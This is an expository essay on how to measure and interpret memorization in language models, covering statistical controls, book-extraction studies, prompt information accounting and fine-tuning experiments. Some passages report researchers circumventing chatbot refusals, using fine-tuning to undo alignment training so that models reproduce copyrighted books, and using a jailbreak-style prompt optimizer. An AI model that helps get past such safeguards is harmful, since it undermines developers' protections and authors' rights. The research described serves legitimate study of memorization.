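With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token suffixes from its training data, against a false-positive rate of 1.84%. For fifty-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio for a reproduced passage having been in the training data, and dividing the corresponding failure rates gives the ratio for a passage the model fails to reproduce.

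| Suffix | Matches if in training data | Matches if not | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | Even odds become, after success | Even odds become, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 4.1 | 0.942 | 80% | 48.5% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 18.5 | 0.993 | 95% | 49.8% |

A failed fifty-token test lowers the odds that the model trained on the passage by only 0.7%, and a failed ten-token test lowers them by 5.8%. Either failure alone is very weak evidence, but failures add up. If 1,000 typical passages from one source all failed the fifty-token test, and the results were independent, the odds that the source was in the training data would fall by a factor of about 1,100.

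The ratio of 18.5 for a success is probably too low. The model matched only one of the fifty-token controls, and that control contained text from before the cutoff. The conformal formula adds one to the number of matches, so one match gives a false-positive rate of 0.04%. With no matches, the rate would be about 0.02% and the ratio about 37.

Often a passage is known to be in the training data, and the question is whether the model memorized it. The same figures help answer this. The model matched 7.54% of ten-token suffixes from its training data. If it would have matched 1.84% without training on them, then about 24% of the apparent extractions at that length could be prediction. At fifty tokens, the share is at most about 5%. A researcher who tested only the training data would have reported the full 7.54% as memorization.

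Probabilistic scoring finds more memorization than exact greedy matching. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token suffix needs a probability above 95% to pass, because some unseen suffixes of that length are almost certain. A fifty-token suffix needs only about 0.0009%. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found memorization in 1.06% of passages with the ten-token suffixes and 2.64% with the fifty-token ones, even though exact greedy matches are ten times rarer at the longer length. At the strictest possible threshold, removing the twelve contaminated controls raised the memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

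These percentages also depend on the false-positive rate one accepts. With the cleaned controls and sampling from the model's full vocabulary, the excess over the controls was 3.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 23% at 10%. Training therefore seems to have left faint traces of many more passages than a strict test can identify individually. At the looser threshold, passing multiplies the odds by only about 3.3, so one can't say with much confidence which passages left those traces.

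### How much of a book a model has memorized

Lawsuits tend to concern a particular book, not a random sample of passages. The conformal test doesn't fit this case, because the passages of a single book overlap and resemble one another. Cooper and colleagues instead score every fifty-token stretch of the book and of a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ends. The highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, becomes the threshold. They then report the share of the older book's characters that lie in at least one stretch scoring above the threshold.

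They did this for Llama 3.1 70B and four books from its training data.

| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
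| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One stretch only | Not reported |

The model trained on *Killer Instinct*, but the book's scores look just like those of the same author's newer thriller. So being an older book in the training data doesn't by itself produce high scores.

Before setting the thresholds, the researchers had to remove quotations from the control text. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has surely memorized, and leaving those quotations in would have pushed the threshold far too high. The researchers used an AI model to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before they removed it. These checks are important because removing high scores from the control can only lower the threshold, which raises the headline figure. The researchers left the older books unchanged.

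The book's fame could also inflate the results. Llama was trained on many summaries and reviews of *The Da Vinci Code*, and this information about the plot makes the wording somewhat easier to predict. Using a sequel with the same hero as the control removes only part of this advantage. The last column, where more than half of the book still passes, is more convincing than the one before it, because plot information would have to make whole stretches 100,000 times likelier than anything in the sequel.

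### Memorized but out of reach

A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorization when comparable unseen text scores lower still. But nobody would ever see the model produce such a passage by sampling. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, it takes roughly 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. That is about 3,000 attempts when p is one in a thousand. When p is 10⁻²¹, it is about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

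Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage should count as "extractable memorization" only if it scores above the threshold set by the controls and a realistic number of attempts is almost certain to produce it. For 100,000 attempts, the number they use as an illustration, the passage must have a probability of at least about 0.003% per attempt. By that standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if near-copies count. The model has memorized 68.5% of the book in total, so about 56% is memorized but cannot practically be extracted word for word by sampling.

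The formula also shows that repeated sampling can be a poor explanation for a long match, despite the common objection that a model sampled often enough will eventually produce anything. No stretch of *The Secret of Secrets* outside the removed quotations scored above 10⁻²¹, so even after 100,000 attempts, the chance of producing any given one would be at most about 10⁻¹⁶. Repetition does matter for short texts. With the forty-token restriction, about 59% of the unseen ten-token suffixes from Wikipedia had some chance of appearing, compared with about 10% of the fifty-token ones. So when someone reports a match after many attempts, as OpenAI complained GEMA had done, the number of attempts weakens the evidence from a short match much more than from a long one.

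Besides sampling, the researchers ran a search that keeps many promising continuations at once and takes about as much compute as twenty samples. It recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that would not have appeared within 100,000 random attempts. However, the search returned 800 candidates for each passage, and the researchers found the right one by comparing them with the book. Identifying it would be much harder without a copy.

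### Long extractions from commercial chatbots

With a commercial chatbot, outsiders usually can't see token probabilities or the training data, so they have to rely on the output alone. A long enough match can make up for the missing information, as it did when Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get books out of four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and then repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards.

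They counted text only if it appeared in the right order in nearly exact blocks of at least 100 words, almost three times the length of a fifty-token suffix. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best runs gave these results.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
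| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorized. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't show which model has memorized the most.

As a negative control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue even the opening. This is reassuring but weak statistical evidence, because zero successes in four attempts is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 53%, and all four attempts used the same book. So the inference that the models store text rests on the length of the matches, as it did with Llama.

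The failures are much harder to interpret. Extraction also failed at the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, with all four models. The book is in Books3, a collection of pirated books, so the developers may well have trained on it. Yet the result was the same as for the novel the models could not have been trained on.

GPT-4.1's low score of 4% can also mislead, because it partly reflects the model's refusal to continue, and the weights may hold much more text. The model produced most of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, then output that the chapter was over and refused to go on. The researchers recovered more text from several books with a more intensive procedure that supplied the opening sentence of every chapter.

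The same model scored exactly zero on *A Game of Thrones*. Much as Llama did with *Sandman Slim*, it wrote its own version of the opening, in which the right character faces the right monsters in a snowy forest.

### Can a model complete text it was never trained on?

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against treating a successful completion as proof that a text was in the training data. People usually check whether a text was in the training data by looking for n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that it shares with training documents. Liu and colleagues used a strict version of this test, which counts a text as part of the training data if it shares even one n-gram with any training document. They asked whether a model can complete a text that shares none.

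Researchers trained several models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers deleted those sequences from the training data, trained a new model from scratch on the rest, and tested it on the deleted sequences.

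When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the full fifty-token sequences, the new model still completed up to 40% of them. They then deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. The model trained on the remaining text still completed about 1% of them, or roughly 1,500 for this model, although none shared a five-token run with anything in its training data.

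In a second experiment, they deliberately made models complete chosen texts. They picked three texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, that were too recent for the models to have seen. They produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each text, none of which shared an n-gram with the original, and fine-tuned models on them. Cutting the text into chunks surrounded by random tokens mostly failed. But when they replaced about half of the tokens at random, in different places each time, even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters often worked too, because a tokenizer splits "THIS Is A stRing" differently from "This is a string". Larger models generally did better.

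These results imply that a developer could search its training data for a text, truthfully report no overlap, and still release a model that reproduces it. Deleting an author's work from the data may not stop a model from reproducing it. And if a model can complete a text that wasn't in its training data, a plaintiff can't treat the completion as proof that the defendant copied that text.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the deleted sequences were still in the training data, because they count a sequence as present if a near-duplicate of it is. For a model, a copy of a famous quotation with one comma moved is the same quotation. Liu and his co-authors did not remove near-duplicates of the text they treated as absent, so many of the surviving completions would be ordinary memorization. Cooper's group adds that the failure of one procedure doesn't discredit claims based on another that has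 proper controls.

Liu's evidence largely supports this reply. For each of a few randomly chosen survivors, the researchers found near-duplicates in the original training data. Under the strictest deletion, the survivors were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They report no "creative generalization." Liu and colleagues also say that completion and presence in the training data mostly coincide, and they criticize the use of n-grams to define presence. The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts, and Cooper's group is unfair to cite Liu's as claiming that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization.

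The patterns are false positives, and matched controls can account for them only if the controls are equally predictable. The controls for a list of Roman numerals should be other lists, not encyclopedia prose. The sequences were also short, at 25 tokens, or about 18 words. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a model could produce a page of distinctive prose without having trained on some version of it.

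The second experiment is more of a problem for Cooper's group, because under their definition a model can memorize a text only if the training data contains a near-duplicate. When half of the tokens in every copy are random, no copy is a near-duplicate by any ordinary standard. In the book experiments, a near-copy could differ by at most five tokens in fifty. The model still learned the exact text by combining many damaged copies, and stored it in its weights.

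An exact match with a long, distinctive text is excellent evidence that the model learned the text in training and stores it. It is weaker evidence that any particular document was in the training data. A model that reproduces a passage from a book, for example, might have learned it from a pirated copy or from hundreds of web pages that quote it.

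## Content supplied by the prompt

In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates tries to show that what people call learning is recollection. He draws a square with sides two feet long and asks a slave boy, who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy answers four feet, but that gives an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates adds three more squares of the same size to make one large square, and cuts each of the four in half with a diagonal. The diagonals enclose a tilted square, and by counting the triangles inside it the boy finds that its area is eight.

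Socrates then argues by elimination. He has only asked questions, and the boy's master, Meno, confirms that nobody has taught the boy geometry. Socrates concludes that the true opinions were already in the boy and that his soul acquired them before birth.

The obvious objection is that Socrates asked leading questions. He drew the diagonals himself, and after that the boy mostly just agreed or read a number off the drawing. The best reply is that the boy gave two wrong answers of his own, dropped them once he had worked out the areas, and could check the right answer in the same way. This seems correct, but it supports less than Socrates claimed, because the boy counted and followed the proof but got the idea of using the diagonal from Socrates. One could test whether the boy's agreement is good evidence by leading him just as firmly towards a false theorem and seeing if he still agrees.

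A prompt that says "Repeat after me" contains the whole answer, so a correct response is not evidence that the model stored it. In a test like the false-theorem test, Cooper and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it. It repeated both kinds equally often. Most prompts supply only part of the answer, and only the rest can count as evidence of what the network stores.

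### Counting what the elicitor supplies

Information theory measures that amount in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and k bits settle a choice among 2ᵏ. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives exactly one output, so someone who chooses among 2ᵏ prompts can get at most 2ᵏ different outputs. Suppose the target is one of 2ⁿ equally likely texts and the weights hold no information about which one. The chance that any of the prompts produces it is then

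P(success | not stored) ≤ 2ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ

If an elicited text contains n bits and the elicitor supplied k of them, the text is evidence only for the other n − k. If k is as large as n, the search could have found a prompt for any target. Real texts aren't equally likely, so n measures how unpredictable a text is, as −log₂ of the probability that a similar model would produce the text if it had never seen it.

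Suppose someone claims that a model stores a particular four-digit PIN. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so n is about 13.3 bits. An investigator who knows the PIN tries one strange prompt after another and reports the one that worked. If a model without the PIN outputs four random digits each time, and a model with the PIN always reveals it, the evidence shrinks like this:

| Prompts tried | Bits supplied | Chance of success if not stored | Success multiplies the odds by |
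|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 63% | 1.6 |

None of the prompts needs to contain a digit of the PIN. The investigator supplies the information by recognizing the right output and discarding the others. Someone who ran the same 1,000 prompts without knowing the PIN would get hundreds of different numbers and have no way to choose among them.

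The same correction applies to real extractions, where it is often small. Cooper and colleagues supplied at most 9.6 bits by picking the right passage of *The Da Vinci Code* out of 800 candidates, while fifty tokens of an unseen novel carry more than fifty bits. In the Munich case, however, OpenAI's thirteen riddles supplied nearly every word of the lyrics that came back in response.

### How much fits into a single vector

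A model converts each token into a vector before processing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary user can enter only the vectors that correspond to tokens in the vocabulary, but anyone with access to the weights can enter any vector, which makes a prompt far more powerful than one limited to tokens.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one such vector can hold. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted a single vector, separately for each text, until the model produced that text from it. In theory, a vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

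L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For the smallest Llama model they used, this comes to 1,931 tokens, of which they achieved 512. With Llama 3.1 8B they reached 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words, with at least 99% of the tokens correct.

The experiments used three kinds of text: passages from old books that the models had probably trained on, fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024 (too late for training), and random words. They measured the vector's contribution as the number of bits of uncertainty about the text that it removed.

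| Text given to Llama 3.1 8B | Longest text recovered | Average information from the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| New fan fiction | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The fan fiction is a negative control, and the procedure works as well on it as on the old books, so recovering a text this way is no evidence that the model stored it. The vector can supply between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, whatever the text. It can recover more tokens of ordinary prose than of random words only because the model already predicts English well, so each token requires fewer bits from the vector. These figures imply that fiction requires roughly three or four bits per token.

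A follow-up, *Progressive Cramming* (2026), adds tokens one at a time until exact reconstruction fails. It also reports that models lose capabilities when they work from such a vector in place of the text. If the vector captured the text's meaning, the model should still be able to use it for other tasks. The vector seems to trigger one particular string rather than convey what it means.

### The adversarial compression ratio

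If a prompt can smuggle in the answer, a natural remedy is to insist on short prompts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a definition. For a model M and a text y from its training data, the adversarial compression ratio is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y under greedy decoding, and the bars count tokens. The text counts as memorized if the ratio is greater than 1. "Repeat after me" fails this test, because the prompt is longer than the text.

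Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers search for a short one with an algorithm originally designed to bypass chatbots' safeguards. The search starts with five random tokens and swaps tokens to make the target text more probable. It then starts again with one token fewer if it succeeded, or five more if it failed. In one case, the researchers added two optimized tokens, "Iron imper", after a request for a famous quote, and the chat version of Llama 2 produced a sixteen-word quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty".

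The result still looks like good evidence of storage, even though one of those two tokens reveals the start of the first word. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a free choice of one token supplies at most 15 bits and a choice of two at most 30. At three or four bits per token, the quotation contains roughly 65 to 85 bits. Even if the two tokens supplied all 30 bits, at least 35 would have to come from somewhere else.

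A ratio just above 1 is much less convincing, because the definition counts tokens, not bits. An optimized prompt can use any tokens in any order, so each can carry up to 15 bits, while a token of ordinary English carries only a few. The ratio would have to be about four or five to be sure that a prompt carries less information than the text. Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss stricter thresholds, including one based on how well a language model not trained on the text could compress it, which would amount to the bit accounting above. They used 1 in their experiments because they believed it had practical value, and they report that text written after a model was trained does not pass this threshold.

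In 2026, Cooper and colleagues found that a sentence spoken years after Llama 2 13B was trained met the published threshold for memorization by that model. They first tested the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", one of the targets supplied with the original code. A 14-token prompt elicited the 17-token line, a target-to-prompt ratio of 1.21. They then tested a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals about being allowed to think of the worst possible scenario. A 22-token prompt elicited the 23-token remark, a ratio of 1.05.

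The Brunson case has two weaknesses. First, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule for success because, in 11 of 16 runs, the original code had reported success for prompts that did not make the model output the target. They instead accepted a prompt if it gave the target's tokens an average probability of at least 90%. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole sentence. Second, the Brunson prompt contains "allowed", "worst", "possible scenario" and several other words from the target, while the Gretzky prompt contains none. Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for such overlaps, which could lower the Brunson ratio below 1.

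One remark passed narrowly, under a looser rule and with heavy hints. This shows that passing the threshold of 1 doesn't guarantee memorization, but it doesn't show how often unseen text passes. A ratio of 1.21 is poor evidence that Llama 2 has memorized Gretzky's line, though nobody doubts that it has.

### Prompts that learn the pattern of the answers

A prompt can also help with questions whose answers it doesn't contain. Researchers discovered this while studying BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks in sentences. They tested it with LAMA, a set of factual statements such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as encoded if BERT filled the blank correctly. Since a badly worded question might miss a fact the model had encoded, they treated the score as a lower bound on what was encoded and looked for better wordings.

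Hand-written prompts scored 31.1%. AutoPrompt, a program that searched for effective strings of tokens, raised this to 42.2%. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) then optimized the input vectors directly and reached 48.6%. The higher scores alone do not show that BERT encoded that many more facts than anyone had realized.

The optimization used about a thousand example facts for each kind of question. These examples revealed which answers were common, even though the test excluded them to prevent cheating. In the data, the answer to "which continent?" was Antarctica 72% of the time. Names also gave clues. Anything with "football" in its name probably belonged to FIFA, and BMW probably made the BMW M Coupe. A simple word-counting program that learned only from the examples, without a language model, scored 24.6% on the test.

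To test whether prompts could exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues optimized prompts for a network with BERT's architecture but with all its weights set at random. This negative control had not been trained on any text, so it couldn't encode any facts. AutoPrompt drew no correct answers from it, but the optimized vectors still drew some, mostly by making the network give the most common answer every time. Prompts could have the same effect on the trained BERT. AutoPrompt's prompt for the office a person held made it answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

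They then divided the test into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the word-counting program could predict it from the examples, or if a BERT with random weights or random word vectors could after training on the same examples. About 10,500 facts were easy and 23,500 were hard.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
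| Optimized vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt's advantage over hand-written prompts comes almost entirely from the easy facts, with a gain of only 2.4 points on the hard ones. By contrast, roughly two thirds of the increase from 42.2% to 48.6% with optimized vectors comes from hard facts, after weighting by the number of facts in each group. The optimized vectors therefore probably did elicit knowledge that earlier prompts had missed.

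Even so, 33.0% is an imperfect measure of what BERT encodes. The hard facts may contain patterns that none of the three programs found. BERT may well have encoded many of the easy facts, since hand-written prompts got 41.5% of them right. Optimizing a prompt can also hide knowledge. For Snowdon's continent, BERT predicted "Europe" from a paraphrased prompt but "Antarctica" from both kinds of optimized prompt.

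One prompt was used for up to a thousand questions here, so it couldn't have held each answer separately. It supplied the pattern of the answers instead, which is harder to notice than a quotation copied into the prompt. A control with random weights can reveal this because any correct answer from such a network must have come from optimizing the prompt.

### Whole books from plot summaries

Both problems, hints in the prompt and patterns picked up from examples, arise in a current dispute about copyrighted books. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can bring out text a chatbot normally withholds. Cooper describes experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface to weaken its chatbot training. The model then reproduced passages of more than fifty tokens from *New York Times* articles. Few people disputed the result, because the text was not in the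 prompts and probably came from OpenAI's earlier training.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (this is not the Liu who studied deleted training sequences). They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at half its length, keeping the order of the sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn such summaries back into the original text. Then they gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt. In one version, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested on books by 32 other authors.

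Coverage is the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five words that also appears in some output. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage averaged 7.4%, and it never produced a run longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books. The highest coverage was 85–90%, and the longest run exceeded 460 words. The paper concludes that the weights already stored the books before fine-tuning, which restored access to them.

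In September 2026, Cooper argued that the coverage figures don't support this. He first objects that a five-word match is far too short, since researchers normally require about 37 words. The scoring compounds this problem by pooling every output for a book and looking for matches anywhere in the book. For a novel of 100,000 words, the models produce about ten million words of output, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" needs to occur in that output only once to be counted everywhere it appears in the novel. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20% to 51% even though no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was supposed to reproduce.

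His second objection is that the summaries can supply the matching words. Liu and her co-authors knew that summaries often repeat phrases from the book, so they discarded any run of five or more words that also appears in the summary. But a model can reassemble a sentence from shorter pieces. Cooper invents a summary in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. If the model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the book has the same words, the match counts, although the summary supplied nearly all of it. The code for GPT-4o even instructs the model to use every sentence of the summary in order, which the paper doesn't mention.

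Third, there is no proper negative control. Cooper wanted the whole procedure, including the summaries, run on books published after the models were trained. The paper instead replaced the novels in the fine-tuning data with machine-written stories and tested the models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The conference abstract by Liu and colleagues describes the outcome as "near-zero extraction", but by their own measure coverage was 19.4% for GPT-4o, 20.3% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for Gemini. Cooper points out that 19.4% can't count as near zero in the control if it counts as a fifth of a book in the main experiment. GPT-4o's coverage of the same novel was 6.3% before any fine-tuning, so practice at expanding summaries had tripled its coverage, while its longest run stayed at 18 words.

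Cooper accepts that a model could not piece together a run of 200 consecutive words from a summary, and bit accounting supports this. A summary half as long as its excerpt can supply at most about half of the excerpt's information, even if every word goes towards the exact wording, and in practice it would supply far less. Picking the best of 100 outputs adds fewer than seven bits, while a run of 460 words contains well over a thousand. Storage is the only reasonable explanation for these long runs.

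### What the revised paper adds

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's note, but it contains new figures that bear on each of his objections. The most useful one breaks down coverage by the length of the longest matching run.

| Books tested | Average coverage | Share of it from runs of 5–9 words | Share of it from runs of 50 words or more | Part of a book in such long runs |
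|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other authors, after fine-tuning on Murakami | 48.5% | 76.6% | 5.6% | About 2.7% |
| Same author as the fine-tuning data | 35.2% | 89.8% | 1.7% | About 0.6% |

The last column, which multiplies coverage by the share from long runs, largely supports Cooper's first objection. By a standard close to the usual one, the models reproduced about 3% of a typical book, not half. But they reproduced much more of some books. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least fifty words, and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. For these books, a claim of large-scale memorization still holds despite the objection.

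In the revision, Liu and colleagues also estimate how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books cover 0.9% of each other on average. When they compared a book with a fine-tuned model's outputs for an unrelated book, coverage averaged 11.1%. Both figures are far below their results, as they say, but 11.1% is higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o averaged before fine-tuning, when it had summaries of the right books. The comparison is rough because the averages come from different sets of books. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning on novels makes a model write more like a novelist and so match more short phrases in any novel, as Cooper had suspected.

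The new evidence on the summaries is mixed. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models, the length of the longest match had almost no correlation with how closely the summary resembled the excerpt. This helps to rule out leakage as the source of the long runs, though Cooper had never attributed them to leakage. It is little help in judging whether leakage explains the runs of five to nine words, which make up most of the coverage. The average summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt and about a fifth of the other significant words.

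The paper's analysis of where the matches came from gives a stronger argument against leakage. The models often reproduced a part of the book that the summary didn't describe, so the summary could hardly have supplied the wording. Among matching runs of more than 20 words, the share that came from outside the summarized part was 39.9% for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. Summaries of 23 excerpts from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all elicited the same passage from elsewhere in the novel.

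Tests on Llama 3.1 405B support the claim that the text was in the model before the fine-tuning. Meta released both a pretrained version and a chatbot version of this model. The pretrained version, which had no fine-tuning on Murakami or practice with summaries, reached coverage of 92.0%, with runs of up to 2,680 words. Chatbot training cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami brought it back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

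Cooper also objects to the paper's suggestion that such outputs could replace the books. A user would need the book to write the summaries, find the matching fragments and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500 for the 81 books. These points matter for market harm in copyright law, but they don't affect whether the weights store the text.

The revised paper still lacks the control that Cooper asked for. Its chance figures come from outputs about the wrong book, so they leave out whatever a summary of the right book contributes. The control would be simple to run, requiring only a novel published after the models' training and summaries of it. If the fine-tuned models covered 15% of that novel, most of the 48.5% could still be attributed to stored text, but if they covered 40%, there would be little evidence of storage except the long runs.

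## Abilities revealed by training or created by it

Fine-tuning a model on one author's novels can't teach it the text of another author's novels, so if it then reproduces a long passage from the second author, it must have learned that passage in earlier training. The source of an ability is harder to trace. If a model solves word problems after practising on them, the practice may have brought out something already in the weights, or it may have taught the model to solve them. People often try to decide between these explanations by pointing out how little the training contained.

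### The argument from smallness

In 2023, researchers found that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models learn almost everything in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them a format.

1. After further training, the model performs the task well.
2. The training added at most b bits of information.
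3. Performing the task without the model would take far more than b bits.
4. So the weights already held most of the information the task requires.
5. So the model already had the ability.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the first four steps precise. They define the complexity C of a task T as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score δ on it. A program that may also use a model's weights θ can be much shorter, and the difference is the information the weights contain about the task:

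I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers counted the compressed size of everything the program needed to adapt the model, including any training examples, extra parameters or prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised OLMo 3 32B to 72.2%. Finding that program took a search through much more data, but the search can't have added more information to the model than the program's length.

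Step 3 is harder to establish, because nobody knows how short a program for solving word problems could be without a model. The best evidence is a negative control in which OLMo 3 7B with random weights scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K under any of the adaptation methods, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. The training examples and standard software, which the count leaves out, evidently can't produce the ability on their own.

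Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a still smaller update. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more probable. Training could change only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. These numbers control adjustments throughout the network in directions fixed beforehand, so many weights change, but the update has room for the answers to only perhaps thirty problems. The model's accuracy on GSM8K still rose from 76% to 91%.

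Part of that gain probably reflects how they measured the starting point. Under a different set-up in the same paper, the same model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after. The results on harder problems are more impressive. Training 13 numbers raised the average across six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights could change. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and that training only had to change the style, for instance by making answers longer.

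A theorem by Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, helps to explain how so small an update can do so much. On average, the number of bits a fine-tuned model saves in predicting an answer equals

bits stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair means correcting the model's general expectations, such as what form answers take. Decoding loss is the information the model has but fails to use. A tiny update can't store many answers, but it can correct the answer format, which can help with every question.

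None of this supports step 5. Suppose a program has one routine that multiplies and another that looks up exchange rates, but nothing connects them. Adding one line to connect them lets the program convert money, which it could not do before, even though both routines already existed. The small size of a change shows where most of the information came from, but not that the information already formed a working ability.

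### Ready, in parts, or quick to learn

Before training, an ability may be in one of three states. It is ready if the weights already carry out the whole procedure but something hides it, such as an odd answer format or training to underperform. It is present in parts if the model can do each step but can't reliably put the steps together. It is merely quick to learn if the model lacks some of the steps but learns them from a little training.

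Under the dispositional definition, a model stores an ability that is ready and doesn't store one that is quick to learn. An ability in parts falls in between. A user who spells out the steps may get the right result, but has then supplied the plan. (A developer who publishes a model's weights should worry about all three states, since anyone can do the remaining training.)

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, show how a model can have some ability at every step of a problem yet appear unable to solve it. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Training that only made the steps more reliable, raising each to 70%, would raise the success rate on the whole problem to about 17% (0.7⁵), roughly seventy times the original rate.

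One study trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 single-step problems in four invented algebraic systems that the models could not have met in pretraining. It then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. The models learned to solve multi-step problems that they could not solve before. The product of the probabilities of solving each step was a good predictor of success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

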